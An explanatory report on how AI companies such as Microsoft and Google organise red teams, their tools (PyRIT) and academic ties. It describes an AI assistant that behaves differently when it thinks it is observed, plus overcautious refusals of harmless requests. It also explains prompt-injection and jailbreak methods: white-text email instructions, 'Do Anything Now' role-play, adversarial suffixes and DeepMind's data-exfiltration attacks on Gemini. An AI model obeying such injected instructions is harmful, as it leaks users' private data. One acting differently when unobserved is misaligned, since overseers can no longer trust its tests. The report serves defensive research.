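# How AI companies staff and scope their internal red teams, and how those teams connect to academic security research

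## What red teams at AI companies do

A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack one of its own systems, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. A blue team defends the system and fixes the weaknesses the red team finds. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, employ red teams to attack their models and products before others do. Many of the attack methods come from university research, and people and money move between the universities and the companies. The companies' decisions about whom to hire for this work, and what to let them test and publish, therefore affect how much outsiders can learn about the weaknesses of widely used models.

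### From military exercises to AI companies

The term "red team" dates from the Cold War, when the red team in military exercises stood for the Soviet Union, as the Washington Post explained in *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue* (2023). Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* traces it to simulations that the US Department of Defense ran in the 1960s. Computer security later borrowed the practice. A company's own specialists break into its network, with permission, and report how they did it. In these older settings, red teams examine people and routines as well as machines. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, notes that such exercises often expose gaps in an organisation that could let a system fail.

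At Facebook, now Meta, AI red teaming began with a contest. In 2018 Cristian Canton, an engineer, gave colleagues three days to find the most striking way to trip up the company's AI systems, according to WIRED's *Facebook’s ‘Red Team’ Hacks Its Own AI Programs* (2020). One group confused the hate-speech filters by mixing languages within a post. Another found a trick that Facebook did not consider urgent to fix, and somebody used it in early 2019 to spread pornography on Instagram. The company founded its AI red team that year, according to Forbes's *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers* (2023). Microsoft built a team at about the same time. Tech Brew describes how one of its members, Amanda Minnich, took control of a partner's machine-learning system by replaying a loop of images to it.

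Those early teams mostly attacked programs that filter posts or recognise images. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the target became a system that answers anyone in plain language, and governments took an interest in the testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The order counted discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse among the flaws, a much wider range than a network security team would look for. Singh and colleagues, who drew on 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events, report that practitioners with a background in older kinds of red teaming often object to calling this work red teaming. These practitioners think that typing prompts into a chatbot leaves out much of what the other fields have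 learned.

### Four jobs under one name

In *What is Red Teaming?*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, tried to settle what "red teaming" means. Its definition covers harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, which take different skills to find. Some company teams also test whether the company's own safety claims are true. To see how these jobs differ, suppose a company sells an email assistant that runs on a large language model. It reads the user's inbox, drafts replies, and sends them when the user approves.

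One team attacks the software around the model. It checks whether one customer can open another's mailbox, or whether an outdated open-source component gives a way into the server. It also sends the user an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the team has carried out a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act against its user's wishes. Like any other security report, the team's report gives the steps to repeat the attack, an estimate of the damage and a proposed repair. The repair is often outside the model. For example, the company might block mail to unfamiliar addresses until the user confirms. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft told Tech Brew that his team targeted the training data and the surrounding software as well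 as the model, and colleagues also tried to work out whether an outsider could steal the model.

A team that tries to provoke harmful output acts like a badly behaved user. It asks the email assistant for a threatening letter to a former partner, or for a message that looks as if it came from a bank. When the assistant refuses, the testers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a well-known example in which a user asks for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story of the kind a grandmother used to tell. The team would report which sorts of request got through and how often, with transcripts that the company can use in further training. Canton told Forbes that a model which "says no to everything" is very safe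 but useless, so the team should also report harmless requests that the assistant refused.

AI companies use both human testers and automated methods to red-team their models. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, more than 50 of its experts attacked the product in weekly rounds, each aimed at particular features and risks, and found risks that earlier tests of the underlying model had missed. Google DeepMind tested its language model Gopher by having a second language model write questions and a scoring program pick out the ones that drew offensive replies, about 500,000 of them. The Frontier Model Forum, which describes both cases, warns that results from human testers depend on how inventive the testers are. Microsoft used its testers' findings as starting points for larger automated measurements and did not treat the weekly rounds as a substitute for them.

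A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in hacking or biology. It examines the underlying model rather than the product. For the email assistant, the team would give the underlying model a simulated company to break into and test whether it can choose whom to deceive, write the bait, use the password it obtains and move through the network without human help. The team reports a level of ability, which the company compares with a threshold in its safety policy, and the launch may depend on the result. Refusals can make a model appear less capable than it is, so Meta runs some of these tests on a variant without refusal training to estimate the most its model could do.

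In Anthropic's red-teaming procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, specialists first identify the obstacles that keep a would-be attacker from causing serious harm. Other experts then test whether the model removes any of those obstacles. They probe it at length, since a single alarming answer proves little. Anthropic turns their findings into tests it can repeat on later models.

The remaining job is to test whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its alignment methods make a model act as its developers and users intend. Suppose the company states in the email assistant's system card, the report published with a model to describe its tests and known risks, that the assistant has been trained to ask for approval and never sends mail without it. The team sets up an obviously artificial mailbox and one that looks entirely real. If the assistant asks for approval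 in the artificial mailbox but not in the realistic one, the claim is false. The finding also casts doubt on other results in the system card, so it is probably the least welcome of all to a manager with a launch date.

Meta did a modest version of this for its model Muse Spark. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that a follow-up analysis of 20 evaluations found evidence that the model's behaviour had been affected in 3 of them. These were mostly external tests whose materials were already public, which Meta thinks may have contributed. None of the 3 concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

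These jobs overlap. Security engineers treat prompt injection as a software flaw, while Meta groups it with jailbreaks under robustness. Still, a company can be very good at one of these jobs and have nobody doing another, so readers learn almost nothing from the statement that it "has a red team."

### The academic field behind the methods

Adversarial machine learning is the academic study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. For example, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it as a green light. The attacker changes what the camera sees without tampering with the car's computer. Attacks on language models also work by changing the input, which in their case is text. In 2023 a team that included Carnegie Mellon researchers automated the search for text that works as an attack and got harmful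 output from leading chatbots. Fortune (2023) reported that the team suspected the nature of deep learning might make the threat inevitable.

Company teams also take a standard for judging defences from this field. They use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to defeat, because old attacks alone are a weak test. For example, if the email company adds a filter for white text, repeating the white-text attack shows only that the filter runs. An attacker who knows about the filter would put the same instruction in ordinary black type, perhaps inside a calendar invitation.

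The field also supplies staff. Canton holds a doctorate from the Technical University of Catalonia and lists adversarial machine learning among his research interests, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography *Cristian Canton*. Stefan Hermanek, who managed the product side of the same Facebook team, led an event there called the AI Red Table for red teamers from industry and academia, according to RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*. More recently, Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a framework that researchers at the University of Maryland and the data company Scale AI developed, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The university is describing its own influence, but its account does show a company testing its model with a partly academic tool.

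### What to ask about each team

What a red team finds depends on whom the company hires and what it allows them to attack. A penetration tester, a biologist and a machine learning specialist will find different faults in the same email assistant. Testers who receive only the finished product cannot say much about the training data, and those who see the model alone will miss a server that leaks mailboxes.

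Whether a red team can delay a release depends partly on whom it reports to. If it reports to the executive responsible for the launch date, the product may ship even after the team has clearly described a flaw. Company documents often don't make clear who can delay a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller safety frameworks than before, but that the frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits.

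Finally, a company has to decide what its red team may publish. Academic careers depend on publication, but a company has reasons, some good and some self-serving, to keep a working attack secret. Security researchers customarily compromise through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner of the flawed system first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days. Employees usually also need their employer's permission to publish.

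### What the public evidence can show

Outsiders learn about internal red teams from job advertisements, company reports, research papers, interviews and press accounts. An advertisement shows what skills a company wanted and sometimes where the post sits in the organisation, but not whom the company hired or whether the arrangement lasted. A system card covers only the tests the company chose to report. Papers explain methods well but seldom mention arguments over a launch. Interviews give the closest view of daily work, but only from a few people, who may have reason to be careful. None of these sources would normally reveal that a red team asked for a delay and was refused. Even successful attacks can go unreported, and Fortune observed in August 2023 that serious hacks, regularly reported a few years before, were "now barely disclosed".

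In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to compare companies using only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these concern red teaming: whether the company tests internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the tests cover all the risks named in the commitment, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

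The average for red teaming was 35%, against 53% for all the indicators together.

| Red-teaming score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 67% | Google, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 33% | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure documentation. A zero means that they did not find sufficient public evidence. IBM recruits volunteers from its own staff to attack its models, but it scored zero because nothing showed that the volunteers covered the risks in the commitment. Microsoft lost one point because it did not make clear whether outside experts had attacked its models, and another because its published testing framework left out self-replication. A full score means that a company described the right activities, but it does not guarantee their quality. The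 study does establish that, more than a year after promising the White House that they would do red teaming, many signatories had not published enough for anyone to check whether they had done it.

The documents have since grown longer, but the information about the people behind them has grown less. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) runs to more than 100 pages and lists a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" among its authors. It covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, dangerous capabilities and the reliability of Meta's own assessments. On one jailbreak test, the share of successful attacks fell from 25.2% for the previous version to 0.5%. The report's single paragraph on governance refers to the oversight and decision-making processes in Meta's safety framework, but does not identify who made the release decision or what part the red team had in it. Forbes gave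 more information about headcount in 2023, when it reported that 350 people were red teaming for Meta that July.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card. It claimed to have run internal evaluations and gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. It publishes more now. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August 2026, has sections on hacking, biology, jailbreaks and self-harm, but none of its headings mentions a red team. In an earlier safety framework xAI (2025) cited the Frontier Model Forum's red-teaming protocols as an industry practice it refers to. On its safety page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company writes that it is hiring safety researchers, with nothing on how it organises them.

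Public descriptions of the red team at NVIDIA, the chip maker, go back to 2023, when the company published an introduction to the team and its leader spoke to Forbes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists NVIDIA among twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Such policies set capability thresholds and promise evaluations, but they leave open who at NVIDIA carries out the evaluations and whether those people can delay a release.

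## Microsoft: a central team that tests products before launch

Microsoft has one central AI Red Team, which attacks the company's models and products before customers receive them. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, says in an SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, that it was founded in 2018, and Microsoft's own publications give the same year. CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which quotes him at length, gives 2019.

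### The team and its staff

At first Siva Kumar recruited cybersecurity experts, as Microsoft did for its other red teams. He told CSO that people used to joke that everyone in his field would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from around the company who studied whether generative AI could do harm without a security breach. Ray reports in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in July 2024, that the two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist.

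The team had to make a bigger change when it received GPT-4 from OpenAI, before ChatGPT became public in 2022. Siva Kumar writes that the team's tools, procedures and list of known failures all stopped being useful. The team had been imitating hostile states and professional criminals, and now it also had to imitate what it calls a "teenager with a potty mouth", who has no technical skill but plenty of time and imagination.

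A security engineer can see that a model has leaked a password, but may not know whether its answer about botulinum toxin would help a poisoner or whether a joke in Telugu is a threat. This explains some of the team's hiring. Siva Kumar lists experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology alongside the security engineers. Team members speak 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, and 95% speak more than one. The team includes military veterans, people who have been in prison, Ivy League graduates and people who did not finish college.

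Nearly all of this information comes from Microsoft or the team's founder, and without a headcount it is hard to know how many experts the team has in each field. CSO mentions a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. If the team has only one of each, a resignation could leave it unable to test for a whole category of harm.

The team belongs to Microsoft's security organisation, according to an advertisement for a principal researcher that was running in March 2026. It is separate from the people who build the products and from Microsoft's traditional red team, although CSO reports that the two red teams increasingly work together. Other staff at Microsoft also attack models. Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models, has safety staff, and an advertisement for one of these jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, AI Safety Post-Training*, includes designing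 red-teaming methods among the duties.

Microsoft has recently advertised for both testers and researchers to join its red team. Microsoft's *Security Researcher*, open in August 2026, is for someone with experience in cybersecurity and in testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The recruit will test products in short bursts before launch and coach developers on fixes. Microsoft's *AI Security Researcher II* is for the red team's research group and is described much more like a university post. Applicants should know adversarial machine learning or a related field, frame open research questions, and design experiments on how agents fail. Microsoft's security organisation also advertised a post that August, *Principal AI Security Researcher* (2026), at $142,800 to $274,800 a year plus equity, though it may not be in the red team.

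The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to Microsoft figures reported by DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

### Copilot Cowork's route to release

Microsoft's 2026 report follows several products up to their release. One is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and does other office work in a customer's Microsoft 365 account. It is similar to the email assistant in the earlier example.

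A product group starts by submitting its plans for review. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated system uses the answers to assign the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI submissions between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 450 cases that year went to a closer "Sensitive Use" review, which covers products that could seriously injure someone, restrict human rights or affect a person's legal status or chances in life. Cowork qualified for this review because it can act by itself.

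The AI Red Team concentrates on new and high-impact technology. It ran about 100 operations in 2025, compared with 2,500 submissions. The two figures cover different periods, and some operations cover several products, but the gap is large enough that the team probably does not test most releases. Those releases probably rely on tests by their own developers and on automated measurement.

For Cowork, the red team helped the Sensitive Uses reviewers identify the main risks, which were jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content and unreliable work. Microsoft does not describe the attacks on Cowork, but Tori Westerhoff, who leads the red team's operations, explained the team's general approach on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Her team looks for the flaw that would hurt people most and designs each test around what the system can access. For example, an agent that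 can change files needs a different attack from a chatbot that cannot.

A successful attack shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, told CSO that the same attack on an AI system may work once in 100 attempts or 90 times in 100. Microsoft's red team therefore passes its findings to a separate Responsible AI Measurement Team, which, Ray explains, evaluates how much of a threat they pose. Other specialists then work on fixes. Microsoft followed the same sequence before releasing Bing Chat in 2023. Its experts spent hundreds of hours looking for risks, and their findings guided the measurements and the choice of protections.

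Cowork's developers themselves measured how well it resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection, avoided harmful output, and kept to its task. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no figures and does not say what it was higher than.

The developers then added protections. Cowork can access only what its user can access, and it warns the user when it detects a possible prompt injection. It also requests approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception could be important, because someone who tells Cowork to answer the morning's mail has arguably already approved sending replies, including any influenced by a hostile email.

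Microsoft released Cowork to customers in its early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It describes the period between the two releases as a chance to find problems in real use while few people were exposed to them. It does not say who approved either release.

### Whether the team can stop a launch

Microsoft's own documents do not support the claim, made in some accounts, that the AI Red Team can block a product. In one such account, the blog post *Inside Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Delafosse writes that the team decides whether a launch should proceed, change or stop.

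Westerhoff compares her team to an "indicator light", the people who run measurements to those who do the full examination, and product developers and platform-security staff to the mechanics. The podcast's host said her work directly informs "C-suite decision-makers", the company's top executives, which implies that others make the decisions. Microsoft's job advertisements fit this description. For example, the January 2026 advertisement for an *AI Security and Safety Researcher* describes product groups as "priority recipients and collaborators", whom the researcher advises on reducing risks.

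In the 2026 report, Microsoft says that a central review decides whether a product is released. The product's developers work with the Office of Responsible AI, and "assessment teams" look at the test results and the fixes. A Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sits above them and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft does not give the red team a vote or a veto in this process. In 2023, Microsoft told the British government that a joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board reviewed OpenAI models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. It did not present the red team as the judge of those models.

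The belief that the red team can veto a launch may come from confusing a compulsory test with the power to act on its result. In August 2023 Microsoft restated a commitment to put all high-risk AI systems through independent red teaming before deployment. A product manager subject to that rule has to wait for the red team to finish, but may then be free to launch with a flaw the team considers serious if the reviewers and executives accept the risk.

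This evidence suggests that the team's role is advisory. Its advice may carry great weight because it reaches the company's top executives and comes from outside the product groups. An executive could well stop a launch because of it. But neither the Cowork case nor Microsoft's account of its two image generators includes a finding that stopped a launch or a warning that an executive overruled.

### Lessons from 100 products

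In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) released a white paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. They included Copilot assistants, models inside larger systems and open-source models, and they worked with text, images and video. The white paper draws eight lessons:

1. Work out what the system can do and where people will use it before choosing an attack. The same model needs different tests as a creative-writing aid and as a tool for summarising patients' records.
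2. Attackers do not need to compute gradients, the mathematical signals that show how a small change of input alters a model's output. Simple, handwritten prompts are often enough.
3. Red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions about known harms, while a red team looks for harms that nobody has written questions for yet.
4. Automation helps testers to cover more of the possible risks.
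5. People remain essential. They have to judge specialist answers, account for other cultures, and recognise when a reply would upset someone in distress.
6. Harms such as biased output are pervasive but difficult to measure.
7. Language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones.
8. The work of securing AI systems will never be complete. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

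Siva Kumar has some evidence of his own for the second lesson. His team searched 4chan, Reddit, Discord, X and other forums for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that a program calculates and an attacker adds to a request. It found none. People instead shared role-playing prompts such as "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to behave as if it had no rules. This is good evidence about casual users, but much weaker evidence about state intelligence services, which would not post their methods on public forums.

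The case study for the seventh lesson concerns an ordinary software flaw in an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source component for handling video files, with a well-known weakness to server-side request forgery. In this kind of attack, an outsider who cannot reach a company's internal machines sends one of its servers material that makes the server contact them at an address the attacker chose. The internal machines may accept the request because it comes from inside the company's network, and the server may pass back information that no customer should see. In this application, the attacker could have used the flaw to gain higher privileges in the system.

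The team records every finding under the same headings: the actor, the technique, the weakness exploited and the resulting damage. In the video case, a hostile user sent a forged request that exploited an old FFmpeg component and gained unauthorised privileges. The actor can also be a user who means no harm, which a traditional security report might not allow for. Another case study examined how chatbots respond to people in distress, where there may be no attacker at all. Others used prompt injection to trick a model that reads images and tested how persuasive a leading language model could be. The video case is the most useful for anyone staffing a team, because extra safety training for the model would not have repaired FFmpeg, and testers who knew only how to write jailbreaks would probably have missed the flaw.

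The lessons are believable, partly because several make the team's work sound harder and less conclusive. But Microsoft chose the cases, and readers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. They do not learn how many operations found serious problems, how many flaws remained at launch, or how often a product group rejected the team's advice. The total number of operations is also uncertain, since the white paper gives more than 80 by October 2024, while the team's paper on its software tool, from the same month, gives more than 100.

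When companies describe their testing, they also say little about what the testers missed. In the 2026 report, Microsoft acknowledges that outside researchers found a way to make Copilot open files without recording it in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers, and fixed it. Microsoft does not say whether its red team had ever tested for this.

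*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader criticism. It examines recent industry cases and surveys the research literature, and finds little agreement on what red teaming includes or what it should achieve. It accepts that companies may use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater". Microsoft's white paper addresses part of this criticism by explaining the method and its limits, but outsiders still have to take the results on trust.

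### What PyRIT automates

The AI Red Team's main tool began as a set of one-off scripts. Microsoft released it in 2024 as open-source software called the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, or PyRIT. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's six components.

A tester might want to know whether the email assistant will write a message that appears to come from a bank. A dataset supplies the request, perhaps inside a template that has worked as a jailbreak before. A converter disguises it, for example by translating it, changing its tone or putting it into Morse code. The target component delivers it to the assistant, either directly or in an email that the assistant will read. A scorer checks whether the assistant complied, using fixed rules or another language model. The orchestrator runs the sequence and can use a second model to improve the request after a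 refusal. The memory component stores every exchange, including the original and disguised requests, so that colleagues can repeat the attack.

PyRIT saves a great deal of typing, but a person still has to supply the ideas. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried it on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password through ten increasingly difficult levels. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker, and it obtained the passwords for the first four levels. On the first, it posed as an ally in distress and asked the chatbot to spell out the password with spaces between the letters. The researchers' instructions had told it to use both tactics and to refer to *The Lord of the Rings*.

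The scorer is another weak point. If it labels a vague answer as harmful, PyRIT will count a failed attack as a success, and if it misses harmful answers, the product will look safer than it is. Microsoft reports that its researchers have found significant problems with the validity of common red-teaming measures and of tests in which one AI system grades another. Westerhoff's colleagues therefore need to read at least some of the conversations themselves before relying on a success rate.

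PyRIT also lets company testers use attacks from academic research. In a partnership with Microsoft, Stanford contributed code for several of them. One was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method for calculating adversarial suffixes that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere published in 2023. Another, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has a language model try many variations of a prompt and drop the unpromising ones. Testers can now run either without building it from a paper. Siva Kumar could not find attacks like the suffix method on the forums, so it is in the toolkit more because of the research literature than because ordinary attackers use it. Including it seems sensible, since a company should know about an attack before it becomes popular.

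### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft also brings in expertise that its own team lacks. In the year to mid-2026 it worked with ten outside firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on specialised dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026 Siva Kumar announced a more ambitious scheme, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). He argues in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team can have all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that the work now requires. Microsoft's own team, for example, covers seventeen languages, which leaves out most of the world's.

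EXTRA has two parts. The first is a set of unrestricted gifts from the AI Red Team to 18 university labs on six continents. The gifts fund research without requiring deliverables, and the labs are supposed to pursue their own questions, so a lab could in principle spend the money on a study that embarrasses Microsoft. Some of the labs study how people can attack or misuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defend computer networks. The second part is a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who will join red-team operations when the internal staff do not know a language, culture or type of attack well enough.

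Microsoft says it left the money unrestricted because its aim is "not to direct research outcomes toward product requirements or predefined deliverables" but to strengthen independent safety research around the world and build lasting ties between universities and working security teams. Yet in the same announcement, Microsoft describes the gifts as funding "the development of new AI safety assessments" and says the research areas reflect problems its red team keeps encountering. Both descriptions can be true if Microsoft picked labs that were already working on those problems, because its choice of recipients would have steered the money without any need for conditions.

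Microsoft has not explained how it chose the institutions, which is therefore the most important thing to know. It named some of them in its announcement but did not disclose the amounts or whether the gifts will recur. A lab would be freer with a single modest payment than with a large payment it hoped to renew, though company money can also influence research in subtler ways.

It is also unclear how much access the researchers will get. Nicolas Papernot, a professor at the University of Toronto whom Microsoft quotes in support of the scheme, says partnerships with industry let researchers use frontier technology and understand how the models work. Funding alone does not provide this, and Microsoft does not promise the 18 labs access to unreleased models or internal test results in its announcement. The specialists in the second part will presumably see more, since they are to take part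 in the tests. Microsoft has not disclosed whether it will pay them, what confidentiality terms they must accept, or whether they may publish flaws they find.

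## Google: a security team, a research group and a dispute over publication

At Google, several groups share the kind of work that Microsoft's AI Red Team does. Google's own AI Red Team grew out of corporate security and attacks products the way a criminal or a foreign spy would. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, security and privacy researchers attack the Gemini models and publish some of their findings in the academic literature. Other groups look for harmful content and dangerous capabilities. The DeepMind researchers' freedom to publish became a public issue in March 2025, when one of them, Nicholas Carlini, left for Anthropic and explained why.

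### The AI Red Team

Google had a conventional security red team for about a decade before it announced one for AI. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) explain that the older team imitates the motives, methods and tools of various attackers: foreign governments, organised hacking groups, political activists, lone criminals and malicious employees. The AI Red Team works the same way but has machine learning experts. Daniel Fabian, who runs both teams, said this expertise was the main difference between them in an interview for Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team*.

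Red teamers start an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what that person can do and what they want. For example, someone who wants to steal a model might trick an engineer into giving up a password, use it to reach a colleague who works on machine learning, and copy the model from there. Only the last step involves AI, so the two red teams often work together. The AI Red Team also simulates prompt injection, extraction of private information from a model's training data, and poisoning of that data.

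Many of these attacks come from academic research. Fabian and Crisp cite a paper on training data by Carlini and colleagues, who got a language model to reveal the names, addresses and phone numbers of real people. The red team tests which published attacks work on Google's products. Some succeed only in a laboratory, while others seem harmless until a product gives the model access to someone's email.

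Google uses "red teaming" only for these full simulations. It calls the search for individual prompts that produce bad answers "adversarial testing" and expects product engineers to do much of it. Microsoft uses "red teaming" more broadly, so counts of red-team operations at the two companies would not be comparable.

The team has few limits on what it may target within the company. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, it may attack only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. This rules out rivals' models, though other Google researchers have attacked those. Team members may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They may not touch real customer data, even when they find a way to reach it, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They keep a detailed log, which helps the blue team tell an exercise from a real attack. Afterwards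 the two teams compare the log with what the blue team noticed.

In April 2026 Google advertised a job on the team in New York, *Software Engineer, Adversarial ML, Red Team* (2026), paying $147,000 to $211,000 a year plus bonus and equity. Applicants needed two years of programming experience, or one with an advanced degree, and a year of work with machine learning. Google preferred applicants with a doctorate and red-teaming experience. The recruit would lead exercises, help product teams fix the problems those exercises found, and present results to audiences including senior executives. Neither the advertisement nor Fabian's two articles mention any power to delay a launch.

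### Other testers at Google

Google's use of the term "red team" has changed. In 2022, Tech Brew used it to describe ProFair, a Google programme that tested products for unfairness. ProFair's staff might spend six weeks to three months checking, for instance, whether an image classifier worked equally well on different skin tones.

Google now has separate specialists for work on harmful output. Its 2025 advertisement for an *Engineering Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team* required seven years of experience in trust and safety, cybersecurity or a similar field, and six years of adversarial testing or similar work. The AI Red Team required far less experience for its New York engineer, although the two posts may differ in seniority.

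DeepMind also has a red team. Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026), from July, describes it as a fast-moving unit within DeepMind's security department that attacks AI agents. It aims to close the "Agentic Launch Gap", the period in which new abilities get ahead of ordinary security reviews. The engineer joins developers at the design stage, well before a formal review, and turns successful attacks into automatic tests for later models. The engineer also maintains a library of attacks "to establish release criteria for new models". The unit therefore helps set the standard a model must meet, but someone else may decide whether to release a model that falls short.

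The security and privacy researchers are closer to a university group. Google's *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026), a job posting from May, offers a salary of $174,000 to $252,000 and the chance to publish papers and work with universities. Applicants with publications in the field have an advantage. The engineer also builds automated attacks, and Google uses the results in internal rankings that guide Gemini's training. A research scientist in the same area can earn up to $301,000 before bonus and equity, according to Google's *Research Scientist, Evaluations, Security and Privacy, DeepMind*. These researchers therefore produce work for both academics and the people who train Gemini, who may not want all of it published.

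Google's safety reports describe the scope of its testing but reveal little about the testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; hacking; AI research; and harmful manipulation. It also describes exploratory work on whether a model might act against its developers' intentions. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) mentions large-scale evaluations and red teaming. The internal safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated tests and explicitly exclude human red teaming, so they don't show what human testers found.

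Google has not always published these reports on time. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It published a six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

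### How DeepMind attacks Gemini

Google did publish one piece of internal attack research in detail. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a year of attacks on successive Gemini models. All 14 team members worked at Google DeepMind. Chongyang Shi and Jamie Hayes led the project, others built the attacks and defences, and a programme manager got the team access to resources.

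In their tests, a user's conversation with Gemini contains a passport number, a social security number or a password-reset token. The user asks Gemini to summarize an email or meeting invitation that an attacker wrote and that contains an instruction to Gemini. The attack succeeds only if Gemini then uses the right tool to send the correct private data to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the data or the conversation, so the same instruction has to work on many users.

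The researchers score each instruction by the percentage of test conversations in which it steals the data. For each attack method, they report the best instruction's score rather than the average. This standard is demanding but sensible, since a real attacker would also send the best instruction.

At first the team wrote its attacks by hand, and some succeeded. But Gemini can respond differently to the same attack each time, and new versions arrived too quickly for people to keep up. The team therefore built programs that propose an instruction, measure how close it came to working, revise it and try again. These programs have run against successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and they can look for new weaknesses in each version as well as replay old attacks.

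Without defences, Gemini 2.0 was vulnerable in every setting: at least one of three attack methods found an instruction that worked in more than 70% of conversations, and a highly successful one cost less than $10 to produce. The team then tried eight defences, such as having a second model rewrite the incoming email, and compared attacks developed without a defence in place with adaptive attacks, which were developed against that defence. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight they did worse, and the researchers suspect that the defence had disrupted the program searching for attacks without making the model any safer.

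For Gemini 2.5, Google added successful attacks to the training data, paired with the responses the model should have given. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks designed to steal a passport number.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
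| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| One model proposes, another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Search over random text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

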